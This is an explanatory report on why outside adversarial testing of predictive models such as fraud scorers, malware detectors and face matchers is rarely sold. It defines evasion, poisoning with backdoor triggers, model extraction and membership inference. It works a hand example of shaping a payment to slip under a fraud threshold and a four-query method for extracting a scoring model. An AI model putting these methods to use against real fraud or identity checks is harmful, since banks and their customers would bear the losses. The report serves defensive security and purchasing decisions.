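# Commercial adversarial testing of predictive machine-learning models, and why attack research is hard to turn into a service

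## Predictive models, the attacks on them, and what a testing firm sells

In an adversarial test, someone tries to make a machine-learning model fail, as an attacker would. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than twenty years, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024 alone. A company can, in principle, pay an outside firm to try these attacks on its own model, but few firms appear to sell this service for predictive models, which classify, score or detect. Some of the reasons are commercial, and others come from the models and from what an attack on them has to achieve.

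### Predictive models and chatbots

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns a class, a score or a detection. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines predictive AI as AI used to analyse historical data and predict outcomes, trends or behaviour. A bank's fraud model takes the details of a card payment and returns a score, and the bank blocks the payment if the score is too high. A malware detector takes a program file and labels it malicious or harmless. A face matcher takes two photographs and returns a similarity score, which a passport gate turns into "same person" or "different person". Generative models, such as chatbots, output text, images or actions instead. They get most of the public attention, but predictive models still made up most industrial uses of AI as of March 2025, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

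Success is easier to recognise with a predictive model than with a chatbot. Whether a payment is fraudulent is a matter of fact, so a tester who gets a fraudulent one past the bank's threshold has plainly succeeded. People who test chatbots mostly try to draw out a harmful answer, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that harm has no formal definition. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, and many of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless. The older research on classifiers had a clear goal (a wrong label), a stated limit on what the attacker could change, and a simple measure (accuracy).

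Predictive models are harder for a firm to test than chatbots because their inputs vary more. Nearly every chatbot accepts typed text, so a firm can write one set of hostile prompts and try it on many clients' chatbots. A fraud model takes a row of fields that one bank's engineers chose, a malware detector takes executable files, and a face matcher takes photographs from a particular camera in particular light. An attack program for photographs will not run on payment records, and one written for one bank's records needs rework before it fits another's.

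The attacker must also change the input without changing what it is. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog will change the label, but Rando and colleagues observe that this is not an interesting attack. Disguised malware is likewise useless to its author if it no longer runs. Someone has to work out which changes are valid for each kind of input.

### Four attacks

The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides the field's common vocabulary. Its current edition, AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025), separates predictive from generative systems and classifies the attacks on each by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to stop other people from using a predictive system, force it to produce wrong outputs, or obtain confidential information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which users get around restrictions on what a model will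 produce.

*Evasion* means changing an input at the time of use so that the model gives the wrong output. Researchers first demonstrated it on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to do it to neural networks. Criminals also use evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. People wore masks or held up deepfakes, pictures or videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure does not show how many attempts worked.

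*Poisoning* means corrupting a model's training data or training process so that the finished model misbehaves. It may misbehave in general, only on a few cases the attacker chose, or only on inputs that carry a secret trigger (a backdoor). Poisoning is hard to do in the real world because it requires some control over training, but models that keep learning from what users send them are vulnerable. Attackers once sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. To test for poisoning, a tester needs either a copy of the client's training process or permission to feed data to the live one, and few clients will give that permission.

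*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, but they can build a model that performs about as well at the same task. The copy has some value as stolen property, but attackers more often use it to prepare evasion attacks in private.

*Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on more closely than new ones, so a simple version of the attack measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if the error falls below a threshold. The attack can harm the person even when the model's output is correct. For instance, if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct guess of "member" reveals that the person has the disease.

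Each attack has an identifier in the taxonomy (evasion is NISTAML.022) that a tester can cite alongside a finding. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) objects that model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model directly, has three identifiers depending on the system and the goal, and proposes sorting attacks by technique instead. NIST has kept its scheme, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project still draws on the 2025 taxonomy and treats predictive systems as a separate use case. The project is writing security guidelines for AI, which US agencies must call "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026.

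### The evasion problem, worked by hand

Most of the published attacks on predictive models that a client might ask about are evasion attacks, and they share one mathematical form. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input and *y* for the correct output. The attacker looks for a change *d*, within a set *D* of allowed changes, such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*.

For a model that returns a score, "wrong" means that the score falls on the wrong side of the client's threshold or is further from the truth than the client can accept. In research on images, *D* is usually a limit on how much each pixel can change, for example by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, on the assumption that a person would hardly notice. Rando and colleagues stress that passing such a test is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. An attacker with a sticker or printed spectacle frames can change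 pixels by more than 8 steps.

A made-up fraud model with three inputs is small enough to attack on paper. Let *a* be the size of a payment in hundreds of pounds, *n* the number of payments the account has made in the past day, and *g* the age of the account in years. The score is

*s* = 0.4*a* + 0.6*n* − 0.5*g*,

and the bank blocks any payment that scores 2 or more. A thief tries to take £500 from a one-year-old account that has made three payments that day. The score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.3, and the bank blocks it.

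Suppose the thief can change each of the three numbers by up to one unit. The thief lowers *a* and *n*, which have positive weights, and raises *g*, which has a negative weight. The new score is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.8, and the payment goes through. More generally, if every input can change by at most ε, the score of a linear model can fall by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 1 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.5.

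However, the thief cannot make the account a year older. This is a feasibility constraint, a limit on what an attacker can change in reality. With *g* stuck at 1, the best the thief can do is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.3, and the bank blocks the payment. If the thief settles for £300 instead of £500, giving up £200, the score drops to 1.9 and the attack works again. The model is the same in each case. Whether it is "vulnerable" depends on *D*, which someone who knows how fraud works has to define.

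Photographs are easier to attack. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. An attacker with a digital copy can alter nearly all of them freely, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker who can compute how steeply the output responds to each input (the gradient) can use those slopes in place of a linear model's weights, change the input slightly, and compute them again. This method is harder to apply to security data. Vassilev and colleagues describe two projects, on detectors of malicious domains, network intrusions and phishing, which both found that attacks carried over from image-like data produced inputs that could not exist.

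Attackers can also target a model's uncertainty estimates, not just its labels and scores. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) extends the evasion problem to models that report these estimates and gives a method for manipulating them. This would matter to a bank that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, because an attacker who makes the model confidently allow a fraudulent payment also avoids the reviewer.

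### Access and measurement

A white-box tester sees the model's weights and code, while a black-box tester sees only its outputs. Some vendors call these "open-box" and "closed-box". Many arrangements fall in between and are usually called grey-box. For example, the tester may know the model's design but not its weights, or may have data similar to the training data.

With the fraud model above, a white-box tester can read the weights directly. A black-box tester who gets the score back can submit the £500 payment and then three variants of it, each with one of the numbers raised by one. Each variant's score differs from the original's by one weight, so four queries extract the whole model. If the bank returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the tester has to search for the points where the answer changes, which takes many more queries. Real models are far more complicated, though Vassilev and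 colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The query budget is the number of inputs that a client lets the tester submit. A tester with a small budget can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the results carry over to the client's model.

White-box tests are a better guide to the worst case, while black-box tests are usually closer to an outsider's position, but neither necessarily reflects how real attackers behave. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that most published attacks depend on computing gradients, which may not be how anyone attacks a deployed system. One of the few studies of real evasion supports this. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped,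 masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The study covered only one product and the pages it was uncertain about, so it would have missed attacks that fooled the detector completely.

Two numbers summarise most tests. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its stated goal. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the tester attacks each one within stated limits. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malware samples, and the tester attacks those 950 and gets 380 past it, the attack success rate is 40 per cent. The detector still catches 570 of the 1,000, so its robust accuracy on malware is 57 per cent, down from 95 per cent without the attack. Including the 50 samples that the detector missed anyway would raise the success rate to 43 per cent, so a report needs to state which samples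 the rate covers.

Both numbers depend on the quality of the attack. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a tester may fail to find one only because they did not try hard enough. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that attackers can often reduce models with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. In one exercise that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers got round 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

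### Four things a client can buy

Suppliers use "testing", "assessment", "red teaming" and "audit" loosely, and a client who asks for one may receive another. It helps to ask whether anyone will attack the model and, if so, who.

In an *expert engagement*, the client pays specialists for one assessment with an agreed scope, period and report. The specialists study the model and its inputs, agree a threat model with the client (a statement of who attacks, for what purpose, and with what knowledge, access and budget), and then build attacks that fit it. This is the product that can handle a constraint like the age of the thief's account, because the client is paying someone to think about it. In a red-team exercise, which is broader, the team plays the attacker against a whole system, including the software and people around the model, and may find a way in that doesn't involve the model.

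A *software platform* supplies the attacks, and the client's own staff run them. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe one from their company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. It covers both classifiers and generative models through a single interface, although their case study attacks a chatbot. Someone still has to connect the model, decide which changes to its inputs are realistic, and judge whether a failed attack means anything.

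In a *laboratory test against a fixed standard*, the laboratory attacks the product with methods that the standard specifies in advance. For example, it might present printed photographs and masks to a face-recognition device and count how many the device accepts. Every supplier's product faces the same attacks, so buyers can compare the results, which they can seldom do with two expert engagements. However, a laboratory that uses only the listed attacks will not look for weaknesses peculiar to one client's model.

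In a *paper audit*, the auditor reads documents such as training records, access policies and earlier test results, interviews staff, and compares the findings with a law, a standard or the client's own rules. This can uncover real problems, such as a training database that anyone in the company can edit, but it involves no attack, so it cannot show how the model behaves when someone tries to fool it. Paper audits and attack testing are easy to confuse because checklists mix them. In a draft list of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) includes penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, alongside event logging, access restrictions and consent. An auditor can check event logging by reading the logs, but can check penetration testing only by asking for the report of the team that did it.

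## Deciding whether a model needs an adversarial test

Large companies run far more models than they could pay specialists to attack. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI, surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders around 2024 and found an average of 1,689 AI models in production per company, according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*. A buyer can rule out many of these with three questions. Does anyone gain from fooling the model? Can that person reach its inputs? Would a cheaper control stop them? (Some buyers have no choice, because a law or a certifier requires a test.)

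### Gain, access and cheaper controls

A thief who fools a bank's fraud model gets money, but hardly anyone gains from fooling a model that calculates how much bread a supermarket should order. People may also gain something other than money. One of the 139 people who work with machine learning surveyed for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) described users who spammed a system to improve their strategy for finding a job.

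The attacker also needs a way to get a chosen input to the model. Anyone with an account can submit a payment, but few outsiders can change what a temperature sensor inside a locked factory records. Some of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed explained why they considered evasion irrelevant: 11 said that an attacker could not access the data, 10 that their application ruled it out, and 7 that nobody would have enough motive. Five others talked about their training data, but evasion attacks don't change training data, so this is not a good reason for a buyer to rule out testing a model.

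*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that developers can now embed models in tools that show no outward sign of machine learning. If a firm considers testing only the models its own data scientists built, it will miss the ones inside software it bought.

Even if someone has both a motive and a way to attack a model, a cheaper control may remove the need for a test. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) suggest several in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. To make evasion harder, a firm can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query the model, add hand-written rules that the attacker must also satisfy, or retrain every few months so that an attack prepared on the old version is less likely to work. To catch tampering with training data, it can attach a cryptographic signature to each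 example and its label, which will stop matching if anyone alters either. Against membership inference, it can use differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to hide the influence of any one record. These controls have drawbacks, since a credit-card check puts off some honest users and the added randomness makes the model a little less accurate.

### What firms say they do

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed a model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the number that lacked the right tools as 25 of 28, but 22 of 25 is the better figure because it matches the detailed results and excludes three government bodies that gave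 no clear answer.

Only 6 of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all 6 were large organisations or government bodies. When asked which one attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, 6 chose model theft and 2 chose adversarial examples, the inputs produced by an evasion attack. (The published counts add up to 29, so at least one is slightly off.) One security analyst, who worried more about phishing and ordinary malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Some of this indifference came from mistaken assumptions. Many analysts thought that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to handle them.

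Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people about actual attacks, and 24 (17 per cent) had seen someone get round an AI system. Only 5 of those 24 described an attack on machine learning, 2 by poisoning and 3 by evasion. Two of the evasion reports concerned recognition errors in self-driving cars that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Of the other 19 people, 6 described data breaches, 4 described ordinary security problems such as botnets, and 9 gave too little detail to classify. The sample may not represent industry as a whole, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups for practitioners.

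In the same survey, organisations had more safeguards in place if they had already suffered a circumvention, thought one likely, or had run models in production for longer. Their size made no significant difference. A testing firm may therefore find its customers mainly among companies that have already suffered a circumvention.

A more recent study from Carnegie Mellon University, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), includes an industry survey with only 12 respondents, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through an alumni message board. Five of them had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, though some of the problems they described were about privacy or general security. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while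 a machine-learning background made no significant difference. With 12 people and several statistical tests, that pattern could easily be chance, but Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried about them more. If the pattern is real, some firms don't ask for tests because nobody on staff knows what to ask for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews the literature and similarly concludes that awareness among practitioners is low. It also finds that researchers mostly study evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

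Larger surveys from 2025 and 2026 show more activity, but they cover AI security in general. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Forty per cent reviewed their tools periodically and 24 per cent assessed them once. An organisation that only sent its suppliers a questionnaire could truthfully answer yes. The survey's detailed questions about AI risk concern generative systems.

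SandboxAQ, another security vendor, asked more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and Europe the narrower question of whether their organisations had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. Only 28 per cent had, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025). Kroll, a consultancy, found that organisations spend an average of 13 per cent of their AI budgets on testing, but that figure includes both testing AI models and using AI to test other security controls.

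In HiddenLayer's survey from around 2024, 14 per cent of IT leaders said that their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on models. That is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring how many firms want to pay an outsider to attack a predictive model, but the figure doesn't separate fraud models from chatbots, or outside testers from a company's own staff. HiddenLayer's 2026 survey of 250 IT and security leaders focuses on AI agents, according to Business Journal Daily. The surveys suggest that budgets for AI security are growing and that chatbots and agents are getting much of the attention.

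### The sceptical case

Firms may have good reasons not to buy adversarial testing. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers at Meta and Norton, use three case studies to argue that academic attacks have little to do with what criminals do.

One of these is the study of phishing pages described earlier. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name and blurring logos. Phishers had used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

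This is good evidence that attackers prefer low-effort methods, but the detector was still worth testing because criminals were trying to evade it and sometimes succeeded. The client should ask for a tester who tries low-effort methods too, because one who only runs gradient-based attacks might miss the weakness that criminals are using.

Another case study describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer's post has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and suspicious activity before it reaches the kind of content classifier that researchers usually attack, so fooling the classifier alone would achieve little. Spammers who get blocked generally can't tell which layer caught them, and the check for automation stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. This argument doesn't apply to a small online shop whose only check is a single fraud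 model, and Apruzzese and colleagues warn that a complicated system is not necessarily hard to evade.

The remaining case study is about the skill an attack requires. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations of page and detector. The winners used only 320 queries, but this took two people 42 days of on-and-off work and deep knowledge of web pages. The fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, probably with automation and little human effort. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

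The competition also weakens the sceptical case, because all seven detectors failed on all ten pages. One contestant working alone needed 12 days, which is not much work for a criminal who expects a large payoff. However, the conditions were generous, because contestants could make unlimited queries and saw the detectors' scores, which a phisher normally would not see.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that firms should not ignore attacks on models, but should weigh the attacker's likely gain against the attacker's costs, then the damage against the cost of a defence. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom they quote, questions why firms should put these attacks first when plenty of more common ones already get past detectors.

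Raff and colleagues, who first circulated their argument in 2023, begin with the drawbacks of the standard defence, a robust model whose predictions an attacker cannot reliably manipulate. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and the result is usually less accurate on normal inputs. Whether a robust model is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

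Their calculation is simple enough to repeat. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, *h* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *k* the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while attacks fool the robust model only as often as normal inputs do. Ignoring training costs, the expected cost per input is

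ordinary model: (1 − *h*)(1 − *A*) + *kh*

robust model: (1 − *h* + *kh*)(1 − *A* + *z*).

The two are equal when

*z* = *khA* / (1 − *h* + *kh*).

If all errors are equally harmful (*k* = 1), this reduces to *z* = *hA*. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks on 1 per cent of its inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Few robust models would meet this condition, and the extra cost of training them makes it stricter.

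The answer changes a great deal if errors on attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If they cost 20 times as much, the break-even loss of accuracy rises to 16 percentage points, so a robust model that was only 79 per cent accurate would match the ordinary one on cost. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. The general advice against robust models is therefore weakest for fraud models, which are among the most likely to need an adversarial test.

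The researchers also rank attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They consider poisoning unrealistic and white-box attacks impractical, because anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. They say model theft and leaks of training data can be solved by other means. That leaves evasion by outsiders with little or partial knowledge, which they consider realistic. In one evaluation they cite, such attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks. However, that rate may be enough for a thief who can try again with another stolen card. The probabilities behind the ranking are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements.

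Most importantly for a buyer, the argument is about building a robust model. Testing a model doesn't make it less accurate, and the results may point to a cheaper fix. Raff and colleagues recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products have staff or an outside contractor catalogue the plausible attacks on each model. They add that as a firm improves its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

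### Incidents involving deployed models

Many well-known attacks described as happening "in the real world" were research. In 2019, researchers found a way to make malicious files look harmless to the machine-learning detector in Cylance's antivirus product. The same year, other researchers got emails past the machine-learning part of Proofpoint's spam filter. Both groups disclosed their findings, and neither attack is known to have led to a crime.

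A vendor that ships its model to the public has a much stronger reason to buy a test than one that keeps the model on its own servers behind other checks. Raff and colleagues accept that Cylance had few alternatives to making its model more robust, because home users could obtain the product and anyone could study a copy at leisure. They consider the Proofpoint attack low-risk because it left other parts of the filter untouched.

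Criminals have attacked face recognition. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the identity check in a government tax system, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. ID.me counted 80,000 attempted attacks in the US. These cases make face matching one of the best-documented targets. Raff and colleagues reply that the tax office could have avoided the problem by issuing cryptographic keys in person. That would probably have worked, but an organisation that needs to check people remotely can't do this. A test would have given the tax office a reason to consider the change before it lost the money.

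Newer cases still come mostly from researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* shows that very small changes to a file can defeat a model used in a production detection system. In December 2025 MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published a case study in which testers used deepfakes to complete a bank-style identity check under a false name. According to SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), the testers worked for iProov, a biometrics company, and ran the attack in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in the subject, and the exercise shows that the attack is possible but not how often criminals use it.

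Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, reports that ATLAS has since added techniques, case studies and a way to filter techniques by maturity. A buyer using the catalogue should check whether each case involved researchers, a company's own testers or criminals, because only cases involving criminals are direct evidence that somebody is attacking.

### Attacks that nobody reports

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts could mean that attacks are rare, as sceptics can argue, or that most attacks never reach a public database.

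When an attack on a fraud model succeeds, the bank's records show an ordinary approved payment. The bank may discover the fraud when the cardholder complains, but it won't learn that someone shaped the payment to fool the model. Even an investigator who has the suspicious input often can't tell a calculated attack from a lucky guess. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures.

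However, this reply can't establish how many attacks there are, because we would expect an empty database whether attacks were common but hidden or didn't happen at all. Surveys don't settle it either. In a 2025 survey for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, 26 per cent of respondents said their organisations had suffered data poisoning, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). Grosse and colleagues, who asked people to describe what had happened, found two cases among 139 respondents, or 1.4 per cent. The surveys were three years apart and used different questions and respondents, but a real eighteenfold rise seems unlikely. More probably, many people tick "data poisoning" for events that a specialist would call something else.

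A firm can learn more by checking a random sample of its model's past decisions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a bank examines 1,000 randomly chosen approved payments and finds no sign of an attack, it can be about 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than 0.3 per cent of approvals, provided that its reviewers would recognise one. The check can still miss rare attacks, and a bank that approves a million payments a month could be letting through nearly 3,000 of them.

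The bank can also look at its fraud losses. If it can explain nearly all of them, hidden attacks are not costing it much now, though that could change if an attacker starts next year.

### A purchase rule

These considerations fit into a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that someone attempts a given attack during the period for which the test's results remain useful, *q* the chance that the test finds the weakness the attacker would use, *r* the share of the loss that the client avoids by acting on the finding, and *L* the loss that the client would expect from an attempt if it did nothing. The test pays for itself if

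*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > cost of the test.

The cost should include the client's staff time as well as the tester's fee. If one engagement covers several separate attacks, the client can add up the benefits.

In an invented example, a bank faces a 20 per cent chance of an attack that would cause a $2 million loss. A test has a 60 per cent chance of finding the weakness, and finding it would avoid half of the loss. The expected benefit of the test is $120,000. The table changes one figure at a time.

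| Case | *p* | *q* | *r* | *L* | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $2m | $120,000 |
| Attack is less likely | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $2m | $30,000 |
| Tester tries the wrong methods | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | $2m | $40,000 |
| Client fixes little, or attackers find another way in | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | $2m | $24,000 |
| Another control already limits the loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $0.5m | $30,000 |

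If the test costs $60,000, the bank should buy it under the starting figures but decline it in every other case. Changing a single estimate can be enough to make the test not worth buying.

The last row shows why a buyer should consider cheaper controls first. Suppose the bank could cut the possible loss from $2 million to $500,000 by holding large payments for a day. Before counting the inconvenience to customers, this would save an average of 0.2 × $1.5 million = $300,000, more than twice the benefit of the test. With the hold in place, the test would be worth only $30,000.

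The share of loss avoided, *r*, depends largely on the client. If nobody has the time or authority to fix what the tester finds, *r* is close to zero and the test is a waste of money, however good the tester is. Kumar and colleagues found that only 6 of 28 organisations would assign staff, which suggests that this was once common. *r* also falls if a thief who can no longer fool the model goes back to stealing passwords.

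The chance of an attack is the hardest figure to estimate. With the other starting figures fixed, each percentage point of *p* adds $6,000 to the value of the test. A buyer who used the 1.4 per cent from Grosse and colleagues would value a similar test at under $9,000, while one who used the 26 per cent from the ISMS.online survey would value it at $156,000. Both figures concern poisoning, and neither was meant for this purpose. It is easier to work backwards from the price of the test. A $60,000 test breaks even at *p* = 0.1, so the bank only has to judge whether the chance of an attack is above or below one in ten. Its fraud investigators can probably judge that, even if they can't give an exact probability.

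The rule works less well for rare disasters. A company that a single attack could bankrupt may sensibly pay more than the expected benefit, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The rule also counts only the client's own losses. If an attack on a car's pedestrian detector would injure strangers, the manufacturer bears only part of the harm, so a test may not be worth its price to the manufacturer even if the total benefit to everyone exceeds that price.

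## Finding a firm that tests predictive models

A bank that wants an adversarial test of its fraud model will find many firms that advertise one. NetSPI's *AI/ML Penetration Testing*, a 2023 sales sheet from a large security consultancy, offers to measure a client's defences against evasion, poisoning and extraction. NCC Group's *AI Security Testing Services*, an undated brochure from another consultancy, lists adversarial attacks, poisoning, membership inference and model stealing. Neither document mentions any predictive model, such as a fraud model or malware detector, that the firm has attacked for a client.

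Anyone can copy a list of attacks from a public catalogue, so a list is weak evidence that a firm can carry them out. A published account of the firm's work on somebody else's model is stronger evidence, if it says what kind of predictive model it was and what the testers tried to make it do. Of 13 suppliers that advertise attacks on models or tests of their robustness, only HiddenLayer, Advai and Resaro have published such an account.

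### Three suppliers with published work

The example closest to the bank's problem comes from HiddenLayer (2024), which describes a red-team exercise against the fraud models of a financial company with more than 50 million users and 5 billion transactions a year. The testers looked for inputs that an attacker could influence to push a transaction towards "legitimate". They also tried to reverse the models' fraud classifications by changing as few inputs as possible. The client received a list of weaknesses in order of priority.

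These are sensible objectives, provided that the testers count only inputs that a thief controls. But the case study gives no success rate, number of queries or example of an altered transaction. It is also an advertisement, and the remedy it describes includes the kind of monitoring that HiddenLayer sells. It is reasonable evidence that HiddenLayer has done this work, but it doesn't show how well the company did it.

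Advai, a British company, began with attacks on images and text. The UK government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) started funding it in 2020, according to DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*. Advai later developed printed patterns that confuse computer vision. Its chief executive says a drone might classify a van as a tree or miss a vehicle completely.

Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* describes tests of a system that checks people's identity from their faces. Advai attacked it with fake images and by manipulating the numerical features that the model uses to represent a face. The tests also showed that the model was biased against certain features, such as beards and glasses, a flaw that would affect honest users too. Advai recommended more varied training data.

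Resaro tested face-recognition products that run on small devices, to check the claims of competing vendors. NIST's public benchmark was a poor guide because it is designed for algorithms that run on powerful servers, and some vendors do not sell the algorithms they submit to it. Resaro's work included presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photograph or a mask, but most of it concerned accuracy, speed and the causes of false alarms. Because most of the work was not about attacks, Resaro is the weakest of the three firms that pass. In another project, Singapore's defence accelerator chose Resaro to demonstrate the benchmarking of deepfake detectors, according to Cap Vista's *Deepfake generation for benchmarking of detection systems*.

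None of the three case studies gives an attack success rate, so the count would fall to zero if the rule also required a measured result.

### Stress tests and attacks

Several other suppliers mainly test whether a model works despite ordinary disturbances, such as poor lighting or a noisy camera. These tests are useful but much easier to pass than adversarial ones. If a linear model reads 150,000 pixel values, each with the same weight *w*, an attacker who changes every value by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by 150,000ε*w*. If the changes are random, most cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √150,000 × ε*w*, or 387ε*w*. The attack is about 387 times as strong as random noise of the same size. Real image models are not linear, but the same reasoning explains why a model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

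Advai's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* separates "natural" weaknesses, which appear when testers rotate an image or change its lighting, from adversarial ones.

Citadel AI, a Tokyo startup, is harder to classify. Its software, Citadel Lens, tests language models, vision models and models that use tables of data, according to the OECD's *Citadel Lens*. A model that uses a bank's payment records would fall into the last group. Citadel AI's *Citadel and BSI partner to provide comprehensive AI assurance techniques* describes automatic stress tests under unexpected inputs and external conditions. These tests could include attacks, but a buyer would need to ask. The company still covers "traditional machine learning models" alongside generative systems and agents, according to CHAI's *Citadel AI*, a listing for health-care organisations.

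LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company, also started out testing predictive models. It worked with the US Army and launched an assessment service for data quality and model robustness. Its computer-vision product finds inconsistent labels, unusual samples and data that has leaked between training and test sets, according to the company's *Powerful Analysis. Made Simple*. By January 2026, it was presenting itself as an AI governance company (LatticeFlow AI, 2026).

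Two software products include deliberate attacks. NavInfo's *Build reliable and trustworthy models* advertises GuardAI, which tests cars' vision models against bad weather, camera distortions and adversarial attacks, and checks for poisoned training data. Knogin's *AI Model Adversarial Robustness Evaluation (IBM ART)* offers a connection to IBM's open-source collection of attack programs. The user names a model, picks a type of attack and gets a single robustness score. The score is quick to produce, but a bank can't learn from it whether a thief could make the changes that fooled its model.

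Adversa AI developed its own technology for testing face recognition and advertised for early adopters, so it was evidently still looking for customers.

### The move towards chatbots and agents

NetSPI's 2023 sheet covered the main attacks on predictive models, but by October 2025 its *AI/ML penetration testing* page listed three services, two of them specifically for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The third, a custom review of a model's data and algorithms, could suit a fraud model, although even its description refers to "your LLM".

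KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing* page had a similar emphasis as of August 2026. It listed four main services, covering AI architecture, applications with AI components, agents and vendors' AI products. Evasion, extraction and membership inference appeared further down, under "supporting capabilities". KoreLogic may be able to attack a classifier, but it evidently doesn't expect most customers to ask for that.

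Trail of Bits, a consultancy known for publishing its work, comes close to meeting the counting rule. Its *AI/ML Security* lists four public AI engagements. One is a four-week review from October 2023 of YOLOv7, a widely used object detector. The entry does not indicate whether the team tried to fool the detector or only examined its code, so the review does not count. The other three, from 2023 and 2026, concern a file format for storing models, an AI agent and a secure computing system at Google.

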